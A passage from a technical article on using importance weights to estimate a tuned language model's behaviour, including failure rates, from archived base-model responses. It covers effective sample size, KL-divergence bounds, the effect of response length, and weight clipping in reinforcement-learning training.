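The two sides are equal only when the weight is the same for every response the tuned model can produce, which means the tuned model is the base model conditioned on some event. A measured KL divergence of 5 nats limits the ESS fraction to at most 0.67%, whatever method produced the tuned model.

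The KL divergence sets no corresponding lower limit on the ESS fraction, because a rare response with a very large weight can greatly reduce the ESS while barely affecting the KL divergence. Suppose the tuned model gives a particular response once in a thousand times, the base model gives it once in a hundred million, and all other responses stay in proportion. That response has a weight of 100,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. Jensen's inequality then allows an ESS fraction of up to 99%, but the actual fraction is 1% because the mean squared weight is about 101.

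So a large KL divergence rules out reweighting, but reweighting may still be unsafe when the divergence is small. This matters most to a developer looking for rare new failures.

### How many samples are enough

The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis makes the role of exp(KL) precise, in both directions. Write L for KL(π ‖ π0) and P_π for probability under the tuned model. If the sample size is n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, the average absolute error of the estimate that divides by n is at most

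‖f‖ · (exp(−t/4) + 2√P_π(log w > L + t/2))

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of the labels under the tuned model. In the other direction, if n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(mean weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P_π(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

The second statement is about the simplest possible estimate, in which every label is 1 and the right answer is 1.

Reweighting fails with far fewer than exp(L) samples because a typical tuned-model response has a log weight near L, which makes it about exp(L) times rarer in the base model. Together, the tuned model's typical responses have a probability of about exp(−L) under the base model, so the developer needs around exp(L) base-model responses to see one of them.

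The probabilities in the two bounds account for the spread of the log weight. If the log weight typically varies by s nats around its average, the required sample size is between exp(L − O(s)) and exp(L + O(s)). The spread s is zero for conditioning on a pass and about 1 nat for best-of-n at any large n. For the Gaussian tilt it is √(2L), which is 2.5 nats when the KL divergence L is 3.17. The theorem's central estimate at that divergence is 24 responses, but a shift of one standard deviation in the log weight multiplies or divides that by about 12.

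Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make the bounds tight, and the bounds are loose for conditioning. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, exp(L) is 1,000, and getting the theorem's error bound down to 0.1 takes about 10 million responses, but 100,000 are enough for a standard error of 0.1 on the mean weight. With only ten responses, the second bound gives at most a 10% chance that the mean weight comes close to 1, while the actual chance is about 1%. In practice, estimates start to work at a sample size of exp(KL), and a precise estimate takes perhaps a hundred times as many responses even in this favorable case.

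Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for the self-normalized estimate, with essentially the same required sample size. The second half of that result describes how the estimate can fail. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the tuned model's responses have a log weight below L − t/2. When the log weights stay close to L, the true share is near zero. But with exp(L − t) base-model responses and a large t, the estimate is almost always exactly 100%, because all the sampled responses have log weights below L − t/2.

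### Why the second moment gives a larger number

The ordinary variance formula gives a larger sample size than the theorem. The mean weight over n responses has variance (E₀[w²] − 1)/n, which for the Gaussian tilt is (exp(2 KL) − 1)/n. Reducing its standard error to 1 takes about exp(2 KL) responses, the square of the number in the theorem. At 3.17 nats, that is about 570 responses instead of 24.

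Both numbers are right, but they describe different errors. If we measure rewards in standard deviations from the base model's mean, the tuned model's mean is m = σ/β. The largest of n Gaussian values is roughly √(2 log n), which equals m when n = exp(m²/2) = exp(KL), so a sample of that size just reaches the rewards typical of the tuned model. The weights' second moment depends on rewards around 2m, because squaring the weight doubles the tilt. At 3.17 nats, m is 2.5 and 2m is 5. Only 0.6% of the tuned model's responses have rewards above 5, so they hardly affect its average label. But when a base-model sample includes such a response, its weight is so large that the estimate is far too high.

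The exponential of the KL divergence thus describes the typical error, while the mean squared weight describes the root-mean-square error, which includes rare but very large errors. The two can differ greatly, as in the one-new-response example. With a thousand base-model responses, the mean weight is almost always 0.999, an error of 0.001. In about one of every 100,000 such samples, the new response appears and the mean weight is about 101. These rare samples raise the root-mean-square error to 0.32, although a developer would almost never see an error close to that size.

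Sanz-Alonso derives necessary conditions that separate the two more formally. Let ε be the tolerated excess of the mean weight above 1, and let δ be the tolerated error in a second quantity. If

n < exp((KL − δ)/(1 + ε)) / (1 + ε)

then with probability at least one half, either the mean weight is too high by more than ε or the reweighted average of log w is wrong by more than δ. If

n < (1 + 2ε + χ² − δ) / (1 + ε)²

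the same holds with w itself in place of log w. The KL condition is thus about estimating a quantity that grows slowly with the weight, and the chi-square condition is about one that grows in proportion to it. Labels with fixed limits, such as a yes or no, are less demanding than either. For the average of such labels, the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis is the better guide. A developer who needs a valid standard error has to satisfy the chi-square condition as well, since the standard error is itself an estimate of a second moment.

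Sanz-Alonso evaluates both conditions, with both tolerances at 0.1, for a Gaussian shifted by m standard deviations, which is the same problem as the Gaussian tilt. For a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, or a KL divergence of 6.1 nats, the KL condition requires 217 samples. Sanz-Alonso's table gives about 10,000 for the chi-square condition, based on a simulation with 100 million draws. But the exact chi-square divergence is exp(m²) − 1, which makes the true requirement about 173,000. The simulation's estimate was too low because most of the second moment comes from the region near 7 standard deviations, and almost none of the 100 million draws landed there.

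In the two-model example with 100 independent tokens, the mean squared weight is also much larger than the exponential of the KL divergence. The mean squared weight is about 2.8 million, while the KL divergence is 8.2 nats and exp(8.2) is about 3,700. The log weight has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, so the number of samples required could plausibly be tens of times higher or lower than 3,700.

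The two criteria don't always disagree this much. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, applied both to sampling methods for rare physical events and found that the required sample size grew at the same rate under either one. They could limit the largest weights by designing the sampling distribution around the event, which isn't possible with an archive.

### Measured divergences

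In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) directly measure the KL divergence over whole responses, in the direction that matters for reweighting. Their base model was a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already trained to write movie reviews. They tuned it to write positive reviews with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They then drew 4,000 responses from the tuned model for each of 512 prompts and found an average KL divergence of 6.76 nats.

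By Jensen's inequality, the ESS fraction is at most exp(−6.76), or one in 860. Reaching an ESS of 100 would take at least 86,000 labeled base-model responses, and about 74 million if the log weights were Gaussian.

The published figures suggest that the Gaussian number may be closer to the truth. With one response per prompt, the KL estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. If that is the standard deviation of an average over all 512 prompts, as it appears to be, the log weight of a single response has a standard deviation of about 0.16 · √512, or 3.6 nats. The Gaussian formula √(2 KL) gives 3.7. This agreement provides little information about the extreme weights, which matter most for the ESS, but it rules out anything close to the best case, in which the log weights have no spread.

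The same experiment also happens to test reweighting in the opposite direction, from the tuned model to the base model. Amini and colleagues tried a popular KL estimator that adds the average of 1/w minus one, which has an expected value of zero, to the average log weight. The estimator gave 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, which means that 1/w averaged about 0.52 over about two million responses when it should have averaged 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability. A shortage of the most heavily weighted responses would have the same effect, and they report that a few negative reviews had extremely large values of 1/w.

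Other recent work compares tuning methods without giving totals in nats. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found the same for a 14-billion-parameter model across different kinds of task. Archives of base-model responses are therefore probably more useful for models tuned by reinforcement learning than for those tuned by supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence is indirect because Shenfeld and colleagues mainly used KL(π0 ‖ π), which is less sensitive to behavior that tuning adds.

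Older measurements come from research on reward overoptimization, in which a model's score on a learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this with a fixed reward model in place of human judges. True reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reported that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

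The table converts these divergences into numbers of base-model responses. The 5-nat row corresponds to the level Amini and colleagues used to separate closer models from more distant ones in a set of reinforcement learning runs.

| Tuned model | KL in nats | Fewest responses for an ESS of 100 | Responses if log weights are Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, reinforcement learning, at the 5-nat level | 5 | 15,000 | 2.2 million |
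| GPT-2 after DPO | 6.76 | 86,000 | 74 million |
| OpenAI's 2022 reinforcement learning runs | about 10 | 2.2 million | 49 billion |

None of these examples involves a current large model writing long answers. The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so the KL totals here don't carry over directly to longer outputs.

Aouad and colleagues reweighted base-model responses to imitate tuned models, applying exponential weights to the 8,192 scored responses for each prompt. The KL divergence of any set of weights on 8,192 responses is at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, so a sample of that size can't represent a model further than that from the base model. They also simulated best-of-n up to n = 8,192, where each prompt contributes only the score of its best response, so any precision comes from averaging over 128 prompts. An automatic scorer made the million or so labels affordable,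 but collecting that many from people would be too expensive.

Their main result also suggests that the problem will grow as developers collect more preference data. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, since a better reward model can support more optimization. Under that rule, ten times as many comparisons allow 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. The minimum number of base-model responses needed for a given ESS then also rises tenfold, or a hundredfold if the log weights are Gaussian.

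## How response length multiplies small differences between models

The weight of a response is a product of token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum:

log w = log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ + … + log ρ_T

Here ρₜ is the token ratio at position t, and T is the number of tokens. A difference too small to notice in any one token can become very large over a whole response.

The average of this sum follows an exact rule. After any given text, the average log token ratio under the tuned model is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Calling it kₜ,

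KL(π ‖ π0) = E_π[k₁ + k₂ + … + k_T]

If the average KL divergence per token is k, a response of T tokens has a KL divergence of kT, even if the tokens aren't independent. The spread of the log weight grows more slowly. If the log token ratios are independent and each has standard deviation s, the log weight has standard deviation s√T.

The mean squared weight grows by multiplication. Let c be the chi-square divergence between the two next-token distributions after a given text. Adding one more token to that text multiplies its expected squared weight by 1 + c. If c has at least some fixed value after every text that the base model can write, then for responses of T tokens

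E₀[w²] ≥ (1 + c)^T

and the ESS fraction is at most (1 + c)^(−T). This also holds without independence. What makes the decline exponential is that the models keep differing from one token to the next.

Since each factor is at least 1, extra tokens can only lower the ESS fraction. A developer can sometimes leave out the ratios for later tokens. For example, if people label only whether the model refuses in its first sentence, omitting the ratios after that sentence keeps the estimate unbiased. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to training. It multiplies the ratios up to the current token and omits the later ones because they only add variance.

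### An example with 0.01 nats per token

Suppose the log token ratios are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token. Token ratios average one under the base model, so the mean log ratio must be −σ²/2 under the base model and σ²/2 under the tuned model. The mean under the tuned model is the KL divergence, so σ² is 0.02 and σ is 0.14. A typical token's probability differs by about 14% between the models, for example 57% instead of 50%. The ESS fraction over tokens is exp(−0.02), or 98%.

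For an 800-token response, the KL divergence is 8 nats and the log weight has a standard deviation of 4 nats, so the ESS fraction over whole responses is exp(−16), about one in nine million.

| Tokens | KL in nats | ESS fraction over responses | exp(KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.8% | 7 |
| 800 | 8 | 1 in 9 million | 3,000 |
| 3,200 | 32 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10¹³ |

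The ESS over tokens is 98% in every row. Every 35 additional tokens halve the ESS over responses, and doubling the length squares the values in the last two columns. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that estimates for 800-token responses start to work at around 3,000 samples, but the spread of 4 nats makes that number uncertain by a factor of about 55 in either direction.

Keeping the ESS fraction at 10% for 800 tokens requires a divergence of at most 0.0014 nats per token, which means the two models' probabilities for the same token are typically within about 5% of each other. For 10,000 tokens, they would have to be within about 1.5%.

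The Gaussian assumption can give a poor estimate of the ESS even for long responses, where typical log weights are close to Gaussian because they are sums of many independent terms. With independent, identically distributed ratios, the logarithm of the mean squared weight is exactly T · log(1 + c), so any error in the per-token figure is also multiplied by T. In the earlier example of two models that write 100 zeros and ones, the Gaussian formula gives a mean squared weight of 14 million, five times the true value.

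Length also matters less for some kinds of tuning than for others. The formula for ideal KL-penalized training includes the reward and the penalty but not length, so a longer response would spread the same total divergence over more tokens. But the total grows with length when every token adds its own difference, as it would with a general change of style or a rounding error.

### Long responses lose their weight

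*Advantage Matching* notes that whole-response weights typically shrink with length, because most token ratios are below one on text from the sampling model. In the example above, only 53% of the token ratios are below one, but the median weight falls from 0.61 at 50 tokens to 0.0003 at 800. *Advantage Matching* treats this shrinkage as a benefit in training because it favors concise reasoning.

This effect of length causes errors in evaluation. Suppose an archive contains 500 responses of 50 tokens and 500 of 800 tokens, and tuning hasn't changed the mix of lengths. Each group should have half the total weight. The short responses' weights will average close to 1, but the long responses' weights will typically average only about 0.2, because most of their expected weight belongs to responses too rare to appear among 500. The long responses then get less than a fifth of the total weight,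 so the reweighted average mostly reflects the short ones.

### When a few tokens carry the shift

The same 8 nats can come from only four tokens. Suppose the models agree everywhere except at four positions, where the tuned model always picks a token that the base model picks 13.5% of the time. Each position contributes 2 nats. A base-model response that makes all four choices has a weight of about 3,000, and every other response has a weight of zero. The ESS fraction is about one in 3,000 instead of one in nine million. The tuned model here is the base model conditioned on an event, which gives the highest possible ESS fraction for a given KL divergence.

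The result is much worse if the tuned model makes the new choice only some of the time. Suppose the models differ at a single position, where the tuned model uses a certain word 10% of the time and the base model uses it once in 100,000. The KL divergence is 0.83 nats, for which the Gaussian formula gives an ESS fraction of 19%. But the mean squared weight is about 1,000, so the actual ESS fraction is about 0.1%. Response length has no effect here, because the ratio for that word is the same at any length.

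### Averages that hide length

A response's weight is the product of its token ratios, but several quantities in training software average over tokens instead, which hides the effect of length. GSPO, a popular training method, replaces the product with the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the product's T-th root. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* notes that the geometric mean is no longer the exact correction for a full response.

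The geometric mean is also used in diagnostics. *Training inference mismatch*, part of the documentation for the training library swift, defines a "sequence-level" chi-square divergence as the average squared geometric mean minus one, to keep it on the same scale as the token-level figure. For the 800-token example, this formula gives −0.02, but the true chi-square divergence, which can't be negative, is about 8.9 million.

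Numerical limits have a similar effect on very long responses. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), a guide to the open-source training library verl (2025), explains that verl keeps the log weight of a response between −20 and 20 nats to prevent overflow. At 0.01 nats per token, a typical tuned-model response reaches the limit at 2,000 tokens, and verl gives the same weight to all responses whose log weights pass the limit.

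Using separate token ratios avoids the product altogether, but the error it introduces can also grow with length. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares the tuned model's true average reward with the value that token ratios give. The difference is at most

A · T² · κ

where κ is the largest KL divergence at each position, averaged over positions, and A limits how far any choice can move the expected reward. For yes-or-no labels A is at most 1. With 800 tokens and κ = 0.01, the bound is 6,400, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. It becomes informative only when κ is below about 1.6 millionths of a nat. The true error may be far smaller, since this is a worst case, but a small divergence per token is no guarantee that token ratios are accurate for long responses.

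### Differences between inference engines

Rounding differences between the inference engine that generates the responses and the software that later scores them can affect every token, so they accumulate as responses get longer.

In their work on training-inference mismatch, Li and colleagues measured this with small Qwen3 models learning Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Responses had at most 377 tokens. One engine quantized the model, storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. Quantization alone contributed about 0.02 nats per token and 8.9 nats on long responses. If the log weights were Gaussian, 8.9 nats would mean an ESS fraction of about one in 50 million, before any tuning.

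Without correction, the smaller model ended at 26.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% when it trained on fresh samples from a matching engine. Subtracting the average gradient direction that the engine's sampling introduces at each position brought accuracy back to 46.5%. Li and colleagues explain that the quantization error stays about the same size throughout training, so its effect doesn't build up from one update to the next.

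A developer reweighting an archive can't use that correction, because the estimate needs the whole weight. Recording the engine's own probabilities at generation time makes the weights correct, but it doesn't restore the ESS, because a quantized base model generates different text from an unquantized one and the weights have to account for that difference as well as for tuning.

Ordinary 16-bit engines are much closer. In the runs by Li and colleagues, their error was below 0.001 nats per token, which over 377 tokens would leave a Gaussian ESS fraction of at least 47%. The same error per token lowers the ESS fraction more in longer responses. With no delay between sampling and training, Huang and colleagues measured an ESS fraction of 1.0 for mathematics problems with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and 0.55 for problems with tool use and responses of up to 12,288 tokens. The tasks and hardware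 also differed, so length may not explain the whole drop. But a total error of only 0.3 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token over a full-length response, is enough to lower the Gaussian ESS fraction to 0.55.

### ESS before a training collapse

The best measurements of ESS over time come from reinforcement learning with delayed samples. Most compare a model with a recent copy of itself, and these two differ much less than a base model and its tuned version. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the copy was at most ten updates old in a schedule of 400 updates.

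Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using 512 responses per update. They capped the whole-response weights at 8 for training but computed ESS from the uncapped weights. The ESS fraction declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling copy and the current model then spiked, and accuracy dropped sharply.

The same order appeared when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with samples up to 12 updates old. That run is weaker evidence about delay because they deliberately used older GPUs, on which rounding differences are larger. In the published abstract and summary, they call ESS a reliable leading indicator of collapse.

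Part of this order follows from the arithmetic. For Gaussian log weights, the ESS fraction has already fallen to one half at a KL divergence of 0.35 nats per response. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00035 nats per token, which would be barely visible on a graph of per-token KL. The experiment also shows that ESS fell early enough to act on.

Their remedy is to take smaller steps when the ESS is low. They multiply the learning rate by

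√(ESS fraction / ESS fraction without delay)

This method treats the ESS as the real batch size and scales the learning rate with its square root, following a common rule for batch sizes. It also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to minimize the variance of the weighted gradient. With both changes, training on samples ten updates old reached 71.6% on MATH problems, compared with 72.0% without delay, and used 93 GPU-hours instead of 134. Training remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old. These results support the diagnosis of high variance, though some of the benefit comes from the baseline.

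### Why ESS fell earlier than the Gaussian formula predicts

Li and colleagues measured ESS over tokens instead of responses. They sampled from a copy of the model that kept its starting parameters for the whole run, so their measurement compares a base model with a tuned one, but the run lasted only 40 updates.

They give a formula for the ESS fraction in terms of μ, the average log token ratio on text from the sampling copy. If the log ratio is Gaussian,

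ESS fraction = exp(2μ)

This is the Gaussian tilt's exp(−2 KL) law applied to single tokens. It equals one half at μ = −0.35 nats.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the formula predicted that the ESS would fall below one half at update 14. The measured ESS did so at update 11, when μ was only −0.15 and the formula still gave 74%. The reason is a heavy tail, with a few tokens whose ratios are very large. Without the Gaussian assumption, the logarithm of the mean squared ratio is

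log E₀[ρ²] = −2μ + (2/3)ν₃ + (1/2)ν₄ + …

where ν₃ and ν₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of the log ratio. They are zero for a Gaussian, and positive values indicate a longer right tail and heavier tails overall. At update 11 the left side was about 0.69. The Gaussian term contributed 0.30 and the remaining terms 0.39, so more than half of the loss came from the shape of the distribution.

In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the differences were also concentrated in a small share of tokens. At update 40, a Gaussian with the measured μ would put 28% of tokens at a ratio below one half, but only 11% had a ratio that low. In runs with the gradient correction described above and no weights, the 1% of tokens with the largest shifts accounted for 78% of the total shift at update 5. By update 40, the share of the top 1% had fallen to 11% as the changes spread through the response. A shift that is concentrated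 early in tuning therefore may not stay concentrated.

Li and colleagues copy the current parameters to the sampling model whenever the token ESS falls below one half. For Qwen3-1.7B with token weights, this alone raised final accuracy from 0.5% to 36.6%. Their full method, which also limits token ratios and corrects for engine error, reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% when the parameters were copied after every update.

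A token ESS fraction of one half is a sensible limit for training with token ratios, but it would be far too low for reweighting whole responses. If the ratios were independent, the ESS fraction for a 100-token response would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

When Li and colleagues removed the copying step from the full method, two of three runs collapsed, but the KL divergence per token looked normal when measured on text from the starting model. On the tuned model's own text, about 90% of the whole-response KL divergence came from tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. An archive from the starting model would contain very few of these tokens, however many responses it held.

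### A collapse with an ESS above 0.95

In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair scientific simulation code, using samples generated one update earlier. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then collapsed to 0.08, while the ESS fraction stayed between 0.950 and 0.978.

Geng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward. An attempt that ran out of tokens or turns usually scored zero, so training discouraged long attempts even when they were making progress. The model went from writing 1,125 tokens per turn to 327, and then ran out of turns more often. When they stopped training on the cut-off attempts, the reward rose to 0.91. This is convincing evidence that training can collapse for reasons unrelated to the importance weights, and that a stable ESS doesn't rule this out.

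Geng and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated ESS over tokens or responses, but it was probably over tokens. They corrected each token separately with a cap of 2, and they trained with a customized version of verl, whose source code calculates ESS at the same level as the correction. Their ESS therefore isn't evidence that whole-response weights would have been usable.

The code also computes ESS after applying the cap, which keeps the result high. No weight exceeds 2, so the mean squared weight is at most twice the mean weight. If the capped weights average close to one, the ESS fraction can't fall much below one half, whatever the uncapped ratios are. Huang and colleagues used uncapped, whole-response weights, so the two ESS figures aren't comparable.

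Even taken at face value, an ESS fraction of 0.978 over tokens is low for responses this long. If the token ratios were independent, the ESS fraction over responses would fall below 0.001 after about 310 tokens. The average attempt at the start of the run had about 39,000 tokens.

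## Clipping the weights

If a few enormous weights cause the collapse, an obvious remedy is to limit them. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c by c, so the estimate becomes

V̂_c = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, c) · fᵢ

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, worked out what this costs. Responses with weights below the cap contribute exactly as before. The others lose only the excess, w − c, so the average error is

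bias = −E₀[(w − c)₊ · f]

where (w − c)₊ is the excess if it is positive and zero otherwise. If every label is 1, the size of the bias is

M(c) = E₀[(w − c)₊] = P_π(w > c) − c · P₀(w > c)

where P₀ is probability under the base model. M(c) is the lost mass, the part of the tuned model's probability that the clipped weights leave out. For labels between 0 and 1, the clipped estimate is too low on average, by at most M(c). How much too low depends on the labels of the responses above the cap. In the three-response example, a cap of 10 takes away three quarters of C's weight. The lost mass is 0.01 × 30, or 30%, and all of it is failures, so the expected estimate of the failure rate falls from 40% to 10%.

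In return, the cap limits the variance. Since min(w, c)² is never more than c · w,

E₀[min(w, c)² · f²] ≤ c · E₀[w · f²] = c · E_π[f²]

and the variance of the estimate is at most c · E_π[f²] / n. With yes-or-no labels, a cap of 10 and a thousand responses, the standard error can't exceed 0.1, however far apart the two models are.

### Best-of-64 with a cap of 8

In best-of-64 selection, a response whose reward beats a fraction u of base-model responses has weight 64u⁶³. Only 3.2% of base-model responses have weights above 8, but they make up 88% of the tuned model's output. Clipping their weights to 8 reduces this mass to 8 × 3.2%, or 26%, a loss of 62 percentage points.

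Clipping raises the ESS fraction only from 3.1% to 5.6%, so a thousand labeled responses have an effective sample size of 56 instead of 31. The same 3.2% of responses still carry about two thirds of the total weight.

The mean of a thousand unclipped weights should be 1 and has a standard error of 0.18. Clipping the weights at 8 reduces the standard error to 0.05, but it also lowers the mean to about 0.38. Because of this bias, clipping reduces the root-mean-square error only when there are fewer than about 75 responses.

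### A cap that grows with the sample

Ionides therefore lets the cap depend on n. The bias vanishes if the cap grows without limit, and the variance vanishes if the cap grows more slowly than n. Ionides recommends

c = √n

as a good general choice when the weights average one. In a test with two normal distributions and a thousand samples, this rule came close to the best cap that anyone could have picked with full knowledge of the errors.

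For best-of-64, the rule makes little difference. With 64 responses, the cap is 8, and clipping lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.70 to 0.65. With a thousand responses, the cap is 32, and clipping raises the error slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21. From 4,096 responses on, the cap is at least as high as the largest possible weight, so it has no effect.

The rule helps when the tails are heavier. For the Gaussian tilt at the same KL divergence of 3.17 nats, a cap of √n reduces the error from 0.75 to 0.33 with a thousand responses. Almost all of the remaining error is bias, and much of the improvement comes from removing rare, very large overestimates.

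The bias can shrink slowly. For weights with Pareto tail index k and a cap c, *Tail stabilization of importance sampling estimators* (2022) derives a bias proportional to c^(1 − 1/k). With n responses, k = 0.7 and a cap of √n, halving the bias takes about 25 times as many responses. Ionides also found that heavier tails call for higher caps. In terms of k, the best cap grows as n^k when k is between 1/2 and 1, because so much of the target's probability is in the tail that cutting it off adds more error than the extra variance would.

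An estimate with a lower mean squared error isn't always more useful. In the three-response example with twenty sampled responses, a cap of √20 reduces the error in the failure rate from 0.89 to 0.37. But a developer who ignored the data and always reported zero failures would have an error of 0.40. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes this extreme, in which a cap of zero removes all the variance and the estimate is always zero. A low cap moves every estimate toward zero, which can make a safety evaluation understate the failure rate.

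### Measuring what the cap removed

Ionides gives an unbiased estimate of the bias from clipping, the average of −(w − c)₊ · f over the sample, and uses it to choose the cap c. The procedure estimates the squared bias and the variance at every possible cap and picks the cap with the smallest total. It performed about as well as a cap of √n in the published examples.

The estimated bias is informative only if the sample contains some of the heavy responses. In the three-response example, 82% of twenty-response samples contain no C. No weight in those samples reaches a cap of 10, so the estimated bias is zero, but the true bias is 30 percentage points. Vehtari and colleagues note that clipping biases the error estimate as well as the estimate itself. They also multiply the cap by the average observed weight, which suits Bayesian problems where the scale of the weights is unknown. Language-model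 weights have a known mean of one, so that step is unnecessary, and it would lower the cap in the samples that contain no heavy responses.

The lost mass is easier to estimate than the bias because it doesn't involve labels. Since the weights average one, one minus the average clipped weight estimates the lost mass. A typical sample of 18 As and 2 Bs gives 37%, not far from the true 30%, even though the sample contains no Cs. This estimate works only with exact probabilities and shared support.

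A developer who can run the tuned model can get a better estimate of the lost mass by averaging (1 − c/w)₊ over its responses. Because this quantity lies between 0 and 1, a thousand unlabeled responses give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The lost mass is worth reporting with any clipped estimate, because a lost mass of 62% means that the estimated failure rate could be up to 62 points too low. Finding the actual error within that range requires labels for the heavy responses, which can't be calculated from the archive if it contains none of those responses.

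### Clipping, masking and tempering whole responses

*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit how changing the weights changes the distribution they represent. If a function φ replaces each weight w with φ(w), the weighted responses represent a distribution proportional to π0 · φ(w). Clipping the weights at c makes this distribution proportional to min(π, c · π0). This is the tuned model with each response's probability capped at c times its base-model probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

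Whole-response weights are unbiased only when they are not clipped, although Li (2025) labels the clipped ones "unbiased" in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*. Li lists typical caps of 2 to 10 for these weights, a range that includes the cap of 8 in the best-of-64 example.

Masking sets every weight above the cap c to zero. This removes all of the probability of the affected responses, not just the excess, and leaves the tuned model conditioned on never producing them. Li recommends masking when the mismatch is severe and the heaviest responses are likely to be garbage. In an evaluation, however, the heaviest responses are usually the ones of interest, because tuning made them much more common.

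Tempering raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. The reweighted samples then represent a model between the base and fine-tuned models, with a distribution proportional to π0^(1−α) · π^α. For the Gaussian tilt, this intermediate model has exactly a fraction α of the reward gain. With α = 1/2 and a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, the ESS fraction rises from 0.17% to 20%, but the estimate is for a model with half the reward gain.

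GSPO's geometric mean, w^(1/T), tempers the weight w by a power of 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues show that the distribution it describes approaches the base model as responses get longer. Two responses with the same average log ratio get the same weight, even if one is ten times as long and so has a far more extreme true weight. GSPO then clips the mean to a very narrow range. In the settings that Shen and colleagues list as official, training drops a response if its mean falls more than 0.0003 below one or rises more than 0.0004 above it.

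The table shows the results of applying each treatment to best-of-64, using self-normalized averages in very large samples. The last column gives the reward's average percentile relative to base-model responses, which would be 50 for the base model itself.

| Treatment | Model described | ESS fraction | Average reward percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | best-of-64 | 3.1% | 98.5 |
| Clipping at 8 | best-of-64 with its heaviest responses made rarer | 5.6% | 97.4 |
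| Masking above 8 | best-of-64 without its heaviest responses | 3.0% | 95.3 |
| Tempering with α = 1/2 | best-of-32.5 | 6.1% | 97.0 |
| Geometric mean, 800 tokens | best-of-1.08 | 99.5% | 51.9 |

Masking discards 88% of the tuned model's probability without improving the ESS. The geometric mean has an almost perfect ESS because it describes almost the same model that generated the responses.

Some training systems use the geometric mean only as a filter. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical bounds. In the earlier example with 0.01 nats per token and 800 tokens, this filter would keep only about 2% of base-model responses. These responses have about the same probability under both models, so they are the least informative about what tuning changed.

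### Clipping each token ratio

Most reinforcement learning methods for language models clip token ratios. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) typically uses a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a response did better than expected, training raises the probability of each of its tokens until the token's ratio reaches the top of the range. If the response did worse, training lowers the probability until the ratio reaches the bottom. In both cases, the token then stops contributing to the gradient. GRPO uses the same rule but compares each response with others to the same prompt, whereas PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. CISPO instead caps the ratio and uses it as a fixed multiplier on the token's gradient, so every token keeps contributing.

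Token ratios don't correct for the text before each token, and clipping makes even the correction for the token itself incomplete. Shen and colleagues point out that because tokens in the same response get different weights, this isn't importance sampling toward any single distribution over responses. These methods use the weights to estimate a direction in which to change the model, and the weighted samples don't represent any model's average behavior.

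Multiplying the clipped ratios doesn't recover the whole-response weight. In the example with 0.01 nats per token, capping each ratio at 1.2 loses 0.7% of the probability at each token, so over 800 tokens the product keeps about 0.3% of the total.

### A cap set by the batch

A fixed range has to suit both fresh samples and badly mismatched ones. In May 2026, Fakoor and colleagues proposed setting the cap from the ESS of the current batch, which other researchers had used as an early warning of training collapse. They adapted the method, P3O, from their own 2019 work on games and simulated robots. Each update has four steps:

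1. Divide the current model's probability of each token by the probability that the sampling engine recorded for it.
2. Compute the ESS fraction e of these token ratios over the batch.
3. Multiply each token's gradient by its ratio or by e, whichever is smaller.
4. Add a penalty for moving away from the sampling model, with strength 1 − e.

Suppose the ratios average 1 and their squares average 1.25, so e is 0.8. A token with a ratio of 0.5 keeps its weight of 0.5, while tokens with ratios of 1 and 30 both get 0.8. Because e sets this cap, there is no clipping range to tune. The penalty has a strength of 0.2. If all the ratios are 1, e is also 1, the penalty disappears, and the update is the same as GRPO's.

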